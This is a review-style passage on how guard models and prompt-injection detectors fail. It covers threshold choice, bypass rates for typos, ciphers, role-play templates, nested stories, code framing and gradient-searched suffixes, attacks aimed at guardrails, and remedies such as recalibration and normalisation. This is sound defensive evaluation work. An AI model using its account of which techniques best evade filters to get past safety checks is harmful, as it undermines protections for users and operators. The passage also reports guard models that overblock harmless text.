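Biswas found an apparent case of a misplaced threshold when he used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. As before, he set its threshold on the direct prompts. The judge's AUROC on hijacks was 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of them at the fixed threshold. It also blocked only 0.1% of the harmless documents, well below the 1% false-positive limit, so a lower threshold would have caught more hijacks without exceeding that limit.

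Biswas calls this a pure failure of the threshold. The evidence doesn't quite establish that, because he does not report the judge's miss rate after moving the threshold, and it can't be calculated from an AUROC of 0.909. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a particular threshold. The paper tested detectors that read a protected model's internal signals. On one family of jailbreaks, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them, because the attacks it had missed scored just below the first threshold.

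The three original detectors had lost their discrimination on the documents. Their AUROC on hijacks was 0.42 for ProtectAI-v2, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the larger and smaller Prompt Guard 2. Biswas reset each threshold so that it blocked 1% of the harmless documents, and the miss rates went up:

| Detector and attack | Original threshold | Threshold reset on harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2, scams and misinformation | 65% | 98% |
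| ProtectAI-v2, hijacks | 69% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), scams and misinformation | 22% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), hijacks | 69% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), hijacks | 97% | 100% |

The original thresholds had caught more attacks partly because they also blocked too many harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 gave some harmless documents such high scores that the reset pushed its threshold almost to 1.

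The judge had the highest AUROC of the four detectors on hijacks, but because it is a general language model, it can follow instructions in the text it is checking. When Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and added text addressed to the judge, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same text lowered the miss rate of ProtectAI-v2 from 68% to 19% and that of the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 56% to 4%, apparently because it resembled an attack.

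### Wording against document structure

To find out why the detectors miss injections in documents, Biswas separately varied the instruction's wording (harmful or harmless) and its placement (alone or inside a document). A harmlessly worded instruction becomes an indirect injection when it is placed in a document, so a detector that recognised injections as such should score it higher there. The table shows the mean scores.

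| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. The larger Prompt Guard 2 fits this account, since harmful wording raises its score far more than placing the instruction in a document does. ProtectAI-v2 fits it poorly, since it scored the harmlessly worded instruction higher than the harmful one when each stood alone, and placing the harmless one in a document cut its score to less than a seventh of its original value.

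Biswas then tested whether the document's extra length could have caused that drop. ProtectAI-v2 gave an average score of 0.007 when the instruction had 600 characters of coherent, harmless text around it, and 0.600 when it had the same amount of neutral padding. The drop therefore depends on the kind of surrounding text, not its length.

These averages do not translate directly into misses. For instance, an instruction with the average score of 0.070 would still be blocked, because ProtectAI-v2's threshold is 0.028. Biswas also describes the experiment as exploratory, because he designed it after seeing the main results. Liu and colleagues' work does suggest that a single word can sway a guard model. They found that the original Llama Guard gave a blank input a 75.5% probability of being safe, but gave the word "unsafe" only 18.2%.

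### Whether the missed injections worked

Roughly two in five injections worked when Biswas had two small open models, the 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, summarise the documents. Some kinds of injection were far more effective than others. The emoji instruction worked every time on both models, while translation worked a third to a half of the time.

The injections that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, 37% to 46% of which worked. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught only 11 injections, too few for a useful comparison. Of the injections that worked, ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64% to 68%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed 53% to 60%, and the smaller one 97% to 98%. These shares are close to the detectors' miss rates over all 210 injections (68%, 56% and 95%), as expected if a detector's verdict is unrelated to whether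 an injection works.

The detectors still stopped some working attacks, but not preferentially. A model trained to ignore instructions in documents could also be much harder to hijack than these two.

For jailbreaks, a fixed threshold can block a smaller share of the attacks that succeed than of those that fail. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) scored 100 disguised harmful requests using internal signals from Llama-3.1-8B, then let the model answer them. Their threshold, set for 5% false positives, blocked 42.5% of the attacks that failed but only 14.8% of the 27 that succeeded. Karne similarly found that monitors mostly catch what the model would refuse anyway.

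### What recalibration can repair

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of recalibrating guard models by rescaling their scores to work better as probabilities, rather than by moving the threshold. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before turning them into a probability, which can make extreme scores more moderate. It lowered the average calibration error on prompts only from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard and from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard. Contextual calibration uses the verdict on a blank input to estimate how far the guard model leans towards one label. It lowered Llama Guard's error to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

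Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it makes no difference to a percentile threshold. It can help when the threshold is a fixed number such as 0.5. Luo and colleagues rescaled scores using only the original type of data, and F1 on WildJailbreak, a set of unfamiliar jailbreaks, rose from 0.559 to 0.667, compared with 0.678 for the best possible threshold. On another set, where the scores were already well calibrated, the same rescaling raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171.

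Moving the threshold also has limits. When Luo and colleagues applied a threshold set on harmless prompts, they detected 3% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with the 25% they would have detected using the best threshold for the new data. When they encoded both harmful and harmless prompts, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, roughly chance level, so a new threshold could not restore detection.

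A developer usually has plenty of harmless traffic and few labelled attacks, so most resets aim at the false-positive rate, which can let more attacks through. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 curated instructions, but MTK then blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which model it was protecting. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. With Llama-2 as the protected model, however, the average share of attacks caught across 12 jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier protection had come from blocking too many ordinary users. Equally small calibration samples of real users' prompts gave lower false-positive rates than the curated ones, so sample size did not explain the original excess of false positives.

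*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a similar problem in a guardrail for AI agents that compares the wording of texts. The guardrail's threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On replies to new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of real failures caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

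A fixed threshold can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts fixed and replaced the model whose internal numbers a probe reads. The threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate. Across 18 comparisons, the actual rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks prompts, never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate, but this does not necessarily restore the share of attacks caught.

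A developer needs recent, labelled attacks to choose a threshold that limits missed attacks. If the guard model's scores no longer separate attacks from harmless inputs, the developer has to change the model itself, for example by training it on paraphrased attacks.

### Estimating errors without labels

Operators sometimes cannot collect any labels because privacy rules forbid people from reading users' messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a separate model could estimate when a guardrail's verdict is right. They used 13 public datasets and three open guard models. In each round, they trained or prompted the separate model with labelled examples from 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one.

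The best results came from prompting GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, with ten examples. Reversing the verdicts it flagged as wrong would raise the average accuracy of the weakest guard model, Granite Guardian, from 58% to 84%. For the other two, accuracy would rise from about 68% to 79% and from 69% to 83%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, checking whether one is right amounts to classifying the text again, so GPT-5.4 served as a second, more accurate guardrail.

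GPT-5.4 returned only a verdict of correct or incorrect, so Faulkner and colleagues used smaller models to estimate probabilities. These estimates were poorly calibrated on unseen datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 0.206, from Microsoft's Phi-4 when it assessed the guard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard. An operator who averaged such estimates to calculate a guardrail's error rate could be badly wrong.

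The estimates were more useful for ranking verdicts. For the same pair of models, they separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.781. Between 33% and 44% of all verdicts were wrong. Accepting only those most likely to be right, and sending the rest to a stronger check, reduced the error rate among accepted verdicts to at most 10%, with 24% to 36% of verdicts accepted, depending on the guard model. This could help with the confident misses that Biswas found, because the decision to refer a text no longer depends on the guard model's own score.

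Faulkner and colleagues used the correct labels to find the cut-off that gave a 10% error rate. An operator without labels would have to use a cut-off chosen on other data, and the error rate could shift again.

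## Bypass rates by type of change to the input

Text from a new source usually differs from the old text in topic, length and wording all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference a guard model is reacting to. Evaluators can avoid this problem by altering a fixed list of harmful requests in one way at a time. Each altered request asks for the same thing as the original, so a rise in the bypass rate must be due to the alteration.

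### Types of change

Bassani and Sanchez divide input changes into mutations, which alter the request itself, and adversarial attacks, which add material meant to mislead the model. They test four types of each.

| Type | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| Typos | Makes one keyboard slip in each important word |
| Disguised keywords | Breaks up, shortens or respells the important words, which people can often still read |
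| Ciphers | Replaces every letter using a standard code |
| Veiled wording | Hints at the request through euphemism or metaphor |
| Role-play templates | Puts the request into ready-made text that tells the model to play a character or drop its rules |
| Nested stories | Sets the request inside a fictional scene that contains further scenes |
| Code framing | Hides the request inside a programming task |
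| Searched suffix | Adds a few tokens that an automatic search has found to change the verdict |

According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, obfuscation works by making a request less like the examples used in a model's safety training. A role-play template can leave the request in plain English and change only the text around it.

MLCommons, a consortium that builds public benchmarks for AI, uses a finer classification, with four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism, so evaluators can state which mechanisms a test covers and which it leaves out. It classifies the kind of harm separately, because the same template can contain a request about weapons or one about privacy.

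### Fifteen guard models on the same requests

Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guard models, plus the general model Mistral 7B with two prompts telling it to act as a judge. They used 100 plainly dangerous requests from a public test set. Software picked the keywords to misspell or disguise, but the researchers wrote the veiled versions by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. They took 84 role-play templates from a published collection of jailbreaks.

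The table shows, for four of the guard models, the share of the 100 requests that each one missed. "Best" means the evaluators counted a request as missed if at least one variant of that type got it through.

| Type of change | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Granite Guardian 3 (2B) | MD-Judge | ShieldGemma (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 3% | 28% |
| Typos, best of 5 | 20% | 0% | 47% | 48% |
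| Disguised keywords, best of 6 | 32% | 0% | 64% | 64% |
| Ciphers, best of 3 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Veiled wording | 32% | 3% | 39% | 49% |
| Role-play templates, average of 84 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Role-play templates, best of 84 | 100% | 8% | 0% | 100% |
| Nested stories, best of 5 | 15% | 0% | 70% | 33% |
| Code framing, best of 8 | 87% | 84% | 99% | 93% |
| Searched suffix, 1 token | 54% | 41% | 78% | 61% |
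| Searched suffix, 4 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Llama Guard 3 8B made up 56% of guard-model downloads at the time of the study. It missed 1 of 100 unaltered requests, so a developer who tested with nothing else would have had little reason to worry. Samples of 100 are small (the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 20% runs from about 13% to 29%), but most of the increases in the model's column are far too large to be due to chance.

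Suffixes found by search were the most reliable attack. A one-token suffix got a request past a guard model 44.5% of the time on average across the 15 models, and a four-token suffix worked between 81% and 100% of the time. The search uses gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the model's output, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Anyone can download these guard models, but an attacker could not run the same search directly on a private one.

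### The average variant and the best one

Role-play templates show the largest gap in bypass rate between the average template and the best one for each request. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the requests in an average template, but each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one of the 84 templates. This is expected with so many attempts. If each template had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the 84 would work is 99.99%.

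The average bypass rate applies to an attacker who picks one template blindly and tries once, and the highest rate in the table applies to one who can try them all and see which get through. If a service suspends accounts after a few blocked requests, the relevant rate would be somewhere in between.

Best rates also depend on how often different variants get the same requests past the guard model. Each of the five kinds of typo, on its own, got between 6% and 13% of requests past Llama Guard 3 8B. The best rate would have been 13% if they had all worked on the same requests, and 47% if they had worked on entirely different ones. The actual rate was 20%, so there was a lot of overlap. Adding variants can raise the best rate but never lower it, so the difference between the best of 84 templates and the best of five kinds of typo partly reflects the number of variants tried.

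### Guard models that block anything odd

Granite Guardian 3 2B looks almost immune to misspelling and disguise. Bassani and Sanchez applied the same changes to 100 safe prompts to find out why.

| Type of change | Harmful requests missed | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% |
| Typos (wrong letters) | 0% | 62% |
| Missing vowels | 0% | 91% |
| Substituted characters | 0% | 99% |
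| Role-play templates, average | 0% | 22% |
| Nested stories | 0% | 100% |

When characters had been substituted, the model blocked every harmful request and 99 of the 100 safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The model came close to blocking everything for several types of change, and a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful inputs.

This affects ordinary users too. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammar errors. The test put a typo in every keyword, which is more than most people make, but a service using this guard model would probably still turn away many people who type carelessly.

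Llama Guard 3 8B did better on the control set. With substituted characters, it missed 10% of the harmful requests and blocked 21% of the safe ones, so its verdicts still helped distinguish the two. Granite Guardian 3 2B also kept some ability to tell them apart on role-play templates, where it blocked only 22% of the safe prompts.

MD-Judge missed none of the harmful requests in jailbreak templates but blocked 89% of the safe ones. It is debatable whether those blocks are errors, since an operator might be happy to block any text that tells the model to drop its rules, even if the question inside is harmless. Still, the result gives little reason to think that MD-Judge's verdicts depend on the question. Bassani and Sanchez did not run safe controls for veiled wording or searched suffixes, so Granite Guardian's low miss rate on veiled requests could come from detecting the harm in them or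 from flagging veiled wording in general.

Three of the 15 guard models resisted ciphers to some degree, even when the attacker had the best cipher for each request, although the paper's text describes ciphers as reliably evading every model. One of the three was Nvidia's Llama Guard Defensive, which missed 50% of the harmful requests. With two of the three ciphers, it blocked every harmful request but also every safe control, so it did not distinguish between them.

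### Rewording a familiar template

A guard model may also do well because its training data included the attack. Bassani and Sanchez checked for this by rewriting the nested-story template while keeping its logic. The table shows best-of-five miss rates for six of the models.

| Guard model | Original template | Reworded template |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 (2B) | 0% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3 (8B) | 0% | 29% |
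| Llama Guard Defensive | 9% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 15% | 68% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 33% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90% | 81% |

The miss rate rose for all 15 models except Llama Guard 2. The researchers infer that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on the original template or something similar. This is plausible for Granite Guardian 3 2B, which blocked every safe prompt in the original template, as though it had learned to recognise the template itself.

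The evidence is weaker for ShieldGemma, which blocked none of the safe prompts in that template. The new wording may also be a stronger attack, since it raised the miss rate of models that had shown little resistance to the original, such as the first Llama Guard (from 80% to 100%). Whatever the cause, a low miss rate on the published template was little help in predicting the miss rate on a close variant.

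Rewording can also weaken an attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that first compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks. Its developers swapped synonyms into 1,440 jailbreak prompts until the prompts no longer resembled the library or 20 rounds had passed. About 16% got past the comparison, but only 1.4% got past the later checks and produced a jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The developers suggest that the swaps may have damaged the features that made the prompts work.

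### Requests that the protected model cannot read

An enciphered request that gets past the guard model helps an attacker only if the protected model can decode it. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested this by giving five small open models 300 harmful requests, each in plain text and six altered forms. It sorted the replies by whether the model helped, responded safely, misunderstood the request, or replied too unclearly to classify.

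The models gave harmful help in response to 22.9% of the plain requests but only 0.1% of the encoded ones, mostly because they misunderstood 65.6% of the encoded requests. Mistral 7B, for example, answered one encoded hacking request with a recipe for tomato sauce. Of the 343 replies that were harmful when the request was plain, 299 became misunderstandings under encoding and only 34 became safe responses. If a test recorded replies only as harmful or harmless, the drop in harmful replies would look like better safety.

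Lighter changes left the requests readable. With emoji or invisible characters added, the models still gave harmful help 17% to 20% of the time, mostly because of Mistral 7B, which had complied with 91% of the plain requests. The study did not test altered versions of harmless requests. Its automated judge also labelled replies as misunderstandings more often than a human checker did, so the true share of misunderstandings may be lower.

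These results come from models with at most nine billion parameters. Maple and colleagues point to research describing a capability threshold below which a model cannot interpret the disguised request, and above which the attack works unless safety training covers the disguise. If a developer replaces a small model with a more capable one behind the same guard model, requests that the guard misses but the small model could not interpret may therefore start to produce harmful answers.

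### The same systems with and without attacks

Maple and colleagues measured harmful replies from eight open-weight models, so their figures are attack success rates for the models' trained refusals, not bypass rates for separate filters. They took 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and submitted each one plainly and after altering it with known jailbreak techniques. With the alterations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

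Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and structured wrappers around the request did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules and two kinds of small perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. Encoding ranked lower here than against separate guard models, where ciphers were among the most effective changes. Maddula found that models often fail to understand encoded text, which may explain the low rate, although Maple and colleagues could not confirm that explanation in their own data.

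Safe replies to plain requests did not predict safe replies to adversarially altered ones. Requests about violent crime drew unsafe replies 1.6% of the time when plain, the lowest rate of the 11 categories, but 16.7% when altered. Across all categories, rates ranged from 1.6% to 20.3% for plain requests and from 14.8% to 22.7% for altered ones. The 1.6% figure comes from three unsafe replies out of 192, so it is imprecise.

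The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that it averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attack and refused, misread the request, or written replies that the automated judge could not interpret. All 264 requests were hazardous, so the test did not measure whether these models would also refuse a harmless question disguised in the same way.

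Several choices affect the figures. The researchers picked requests that most of 12 screening systems had handled safely but at least two had not. They also chose the attack settings that worked best on three development models, one of which was among the eight models tested. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly marked 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Comparing types of attack is more informative than looking at any single rate, though the judge may also be less accurate on some types than others.

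MLCommons' earlier *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covered more systems, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade under attack than without it. Of those, 29 fell by one grade and six by two. The gap for text systems was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the later figure of 7.6 points as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

### Attacks refined against guardrails

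Kang and colleagues' GuardSet-X benchmark includes attacks aimed specifically at guardrails. These attacks add text meant to redefine the risk categories, distract the guardrail with an extra reasoning task, or give it orders. Automatic methods then refine the text using the guardrail's responses. The researchers report results for the five guardrails they considered most advanced.

| Guardrail | Average attack success rate |
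|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% |

These are bypass rates, since "attack success" here means only that the guardrail passed the text. The researchers used only examples that all five guardrails had caught when unaltered, so every miss is due to the attack. This leaves out the harder cases. On the benchmark's messaging and posting section, for instance, Granite Guardian 5B caught only 65.5% of unsafe examples before any attack. A developer who wants the total bypass rate under attack would have to count those misses too.

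Subject matter had a strong effect on bypass rates. WildGuard's rate was 3.6% in finance and 35.6% for examples based on the EU's data protection law, and LLM Guard's ranged from 33.2% to 99.1% across the same two areas. In the section based on the EU's AI Act, the guardrails were bypassed less often on practices that the law bans outright than on those it regulates less strictly. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because the severe cases are clearer and developers train less on the milder ones.

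Granite Guardian comes last here, although its sister models were among the hardest to fool with typos, disguise and templates in the tests by Bassani and Sanchez. The model sizes differ, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Still, operators choosing a guard model might reach opposite conclusions depending on which ranking they used.

### False alarms as the goal of an attack

An attacker may also want a guardrail to block harmless inputs. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied this attack on guard models that check images together with text. In its scenario, a competitor posts slightly altered photographs of ordinary scenes online. People download the pictures and upload them to a service, which refuses to process them.

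The researchers altered the images so that a guard model's internal representation of them moved towards that of a varied collection of unsafe images. Matching a collection worked better than matching a single unsafe image, and made the attack less dependent on what the user typed, which the attacker can't know in advance. When the altered images were paired with realistic user requests, four guard models blocked them 70% to 86% of the time, but almost never blocked the originals. The attacker could also choose the label the guard model assigned, such as violent crime, and this worked for about 80% of images on Llama Guard 3 Vision.

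The attacker needs full access to the guard model. Images made to fool one of the four models worked on the other three less than 4% of the time, so a service with a private guard model would be much harder to disrupt this way. Simple processing of the images before the check gave only partial protection. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, compressing the images lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61.4%.

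An operator who responded to the complaints by raising the threshold would let more harmful inputs through.

### Training on reworded and misspelled text

If a guard model's verdict changes with the wording, a developer can train it on several wordings of the same text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applies this method to guard models that check an assistant's replies. One such model rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." 98% likely to be safe, but rated another polite refusal only 41% likely to be safe.

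Their method needs no human labels:

1. A language model writes paraphrases of a reply and discards any that it thinks have changed the meaning.
2. The guard model scores every paraphrase.
3. A rule picks one target score for the whole group.
4. Training moves each score in the group towards the target.

Using the average as the target made verdicts consistent partly by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy fell. The researchers therefore chose a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, and a higher one when a few looked much less safe. This improved accuracy on a standard test for five of the six models and barely changed it for the sixth.

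The paper measured consistency with the label flip rate, the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Before training, the six models reversed their verdict on 36% to 75% of the replies they had confidently rated unsafe. After training, this fell to about 10% on average for the larger models and 7% for the smaller ones. The paper's headline flip rates, such as a fall from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B, give equal weight to the confidently safe, uncertain and confidently unsafe groups, so the share of all replies that flip could be much lower if most replies are confidently safe.

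The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe replies fell for all six models, but flips among confidently safe ones rose for three. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, for example, the flip rate among confidently safe replies rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

Some of the measured flips may be correct verdicts, because the paraphrase filter also accepts pairs that differ in meaning. In a check against human ratings, only 64% of the accepted pairs met the researchers' standard for equivalent meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but kept only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. The method also trains the guard model to give consistent verdicts, whether or not they are correct. If the model flags a harmful reply in only one of ten wordings, the method treats that correct verdict as an outlier, and training could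 remove it.

Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling, the rescaling of scores described earlier, cut flips among ShieldGemma's uncertain replies from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, so it changed no verdicts and only moved replies from one confidence group to another. The study tested only natural rewording, so it gives no bypass rate for an attacker who searches for a wording that works.

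Training on altered text isn't always the best remedy. David and colleagues studied a probe that reads a protected model's activations at the end of the user's message. Typos averaging 3.3 character edits per message cut the share of malicious prompts the probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, and resetting the threshold could not restore its original performance. Each typo strongly disturbs the activations where it occurs, but most of the disturbance disappears within about ten tokens.

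Training the probe on misspelled text reduced the loss from 12.0 percentage points to 3.7. Adding a short fixed passage after the message and taking the probe's reading there reduced it to 0.6, because the effect of the typos had mostly faded by that point. Probes that combine readings from many positions had more trouble with typos spread through the whole message. The probe tests used only one protected model, and none of the typos were chosen by an attacker to beat the new design.

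### Cleaning the input first

Input normalisation converts odd text into a standard form before the guard model reads it. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, rejoins words split by spaces, and reverses common character substitutions. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone, since changing those could damage legitimate text.

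Six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions on 520 prompts without this step and 3.0% with it. Look-alike letters had no effect once the step was added. The developers concede that the test was partly circular, because their software was undoing alterations they had made themselves. They don't present it as evidence that the software works against an attacker who adapts.

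The stage at which a developer applies normalisation also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, found that normalising the training data removed altered examples the detector could have learned from. Its developers therefore trained the detector on raw text and normalised only the text being checked.

Normalisation takes little computation, and it suits typos and look-alike letters because they have a standard form to restore. It does little against veiled wording or role-play, where every word may already be spelled correctly. Software can also decode a known cipher, but only if someone has anticipated its use.

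### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Bassani and Sanchez say that their unsafe prompts have only "negative predictive power". A guard model that misses a request has a real weakness, but one that catches every request has been shown to handle only those requests in those forms. The prompts were short, in English and plainly dangerous, so Bassani and Sanchez expect subtler requests to be harder to catch.

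MD-Judge caught all 100 requests in each of 84 role-play templates, a total of 8,400 tests. But it missed up to 70% of the same requests when they were placed inside a nested story, a closely related technique. Testing more templates would have made the estimate for templates more precise but would not have revealed this weakness.

Published attacks also lose value as tests once developers can train on them. Maple and colleagues therefore keep their attack prompts private and give auditors controlled access. This makes it harder to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the attacks, which still come from known techniques. To estimate how a guardrail handles unfamiliar attacks, evaluators need newly written prompts and attackers who can respond to its verdicts.

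## Tests with new prompts and with attackers who adapt

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts, and Young describes it as the model that generalised best.

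### What the drop in accuracy measures

Accuracy counts verdicts on harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two sets had different proportions of each. By Young's totals, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard model that passed every prompt would score those same percentages, so its accuracy would drop 31 points even though it caught no harmful prompts in either set.

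Young's figures can also be used to estimate the share of harmful prompts that each model caught. The table below gives ranges because it is unknown how each model handled the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
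| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real. Its bypass rate rose from about 10% to at least 64%. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the mixture accounts for nearly all of its drop. (It caught far more of the plainly worded requests that Bassani and Sanchez used. Most of Young's public harmful prompts are jailbreak texts.)

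Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's performance had little room to fall, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and also misclassified a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of giving a verdict. Nvidia's Nemotron guard model did this in 13.6% of its responses, and both models sometimes wrote the material they were supposed to block. An operator can limit the damage by discarding any response that isn't a recognisable verdict and blocking the prompt.

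### Contamination or unfamiliar style

The 57-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on a set of 145 prompts is about eight points. Young suggests that it may come from contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included test prompts or close copies of them. But the new prompts also differed from the public ones in style, and many put the request in a business or research setting. Across the models, the error rate was 96.8% on the 28 prompts with a corporate framing and 76.6% on the 47 with a research framing. On the plain requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, it ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% depending on the category.

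Some of the new prompts are also hard to call harmful. One is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and another is a request to a shop for a late refund because of a death in the family. Young counted a miss whenever a guard model let one of these through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guard model that enforces a policy on violence or crime isn't built to flag refund requests.

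Young accepts that the data cannot prove contamination, and that overfitting to a style of prompt could produce the same gap. The study did not include new prompts written in the style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard had also done badly on those, memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a small guard model, tests the two explanations more directly. The model's training data overlapped with one category of a public jailbreak test, but removing the whole category lowered the share of attacks caught only from 80.6% to 78.4%. Even that small drop may not be due to contamination, because the removal also took out an entire type of attack. On a different test, the model caught 99.9% of prompt injections, but it had seen part of the set in training, and the paper warns against treating that figure as an independent estimate.

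*GuardNet* (2026) reports a much larger effect. ProtectAI-v2, one of the detectors that Biswas tested, had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on one described as unseen. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the second test consisted of plain requests from JailbreakBench, which don't contain the injected instructions that ProtectAI-v2 is designed to detect. It would have scored close to zero even without memorisation. JailbreakBench is also one of the collections that Young classed as public, so whether a prompt counts as new depends on what each model was trained on.

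Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, separates the two explanations most clearly. Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts. On new prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.997. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Both tests used prompts absent from training, so memorising individual prompts cannot explain the difference, and the probes must have partly learned to recognise the source of a text.

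Such a shortcut works well in testing because many datasets contain only one kind of text. Of the 17 datasets Fomin had after merging two closely related ones, six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A probe that recognises office emails can label them all harmless without detecting whether they contain an attack. A separate classifier identified which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. The gap also appeared in five datasets that contained both kinds of text, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training. Standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources did not close the gap.

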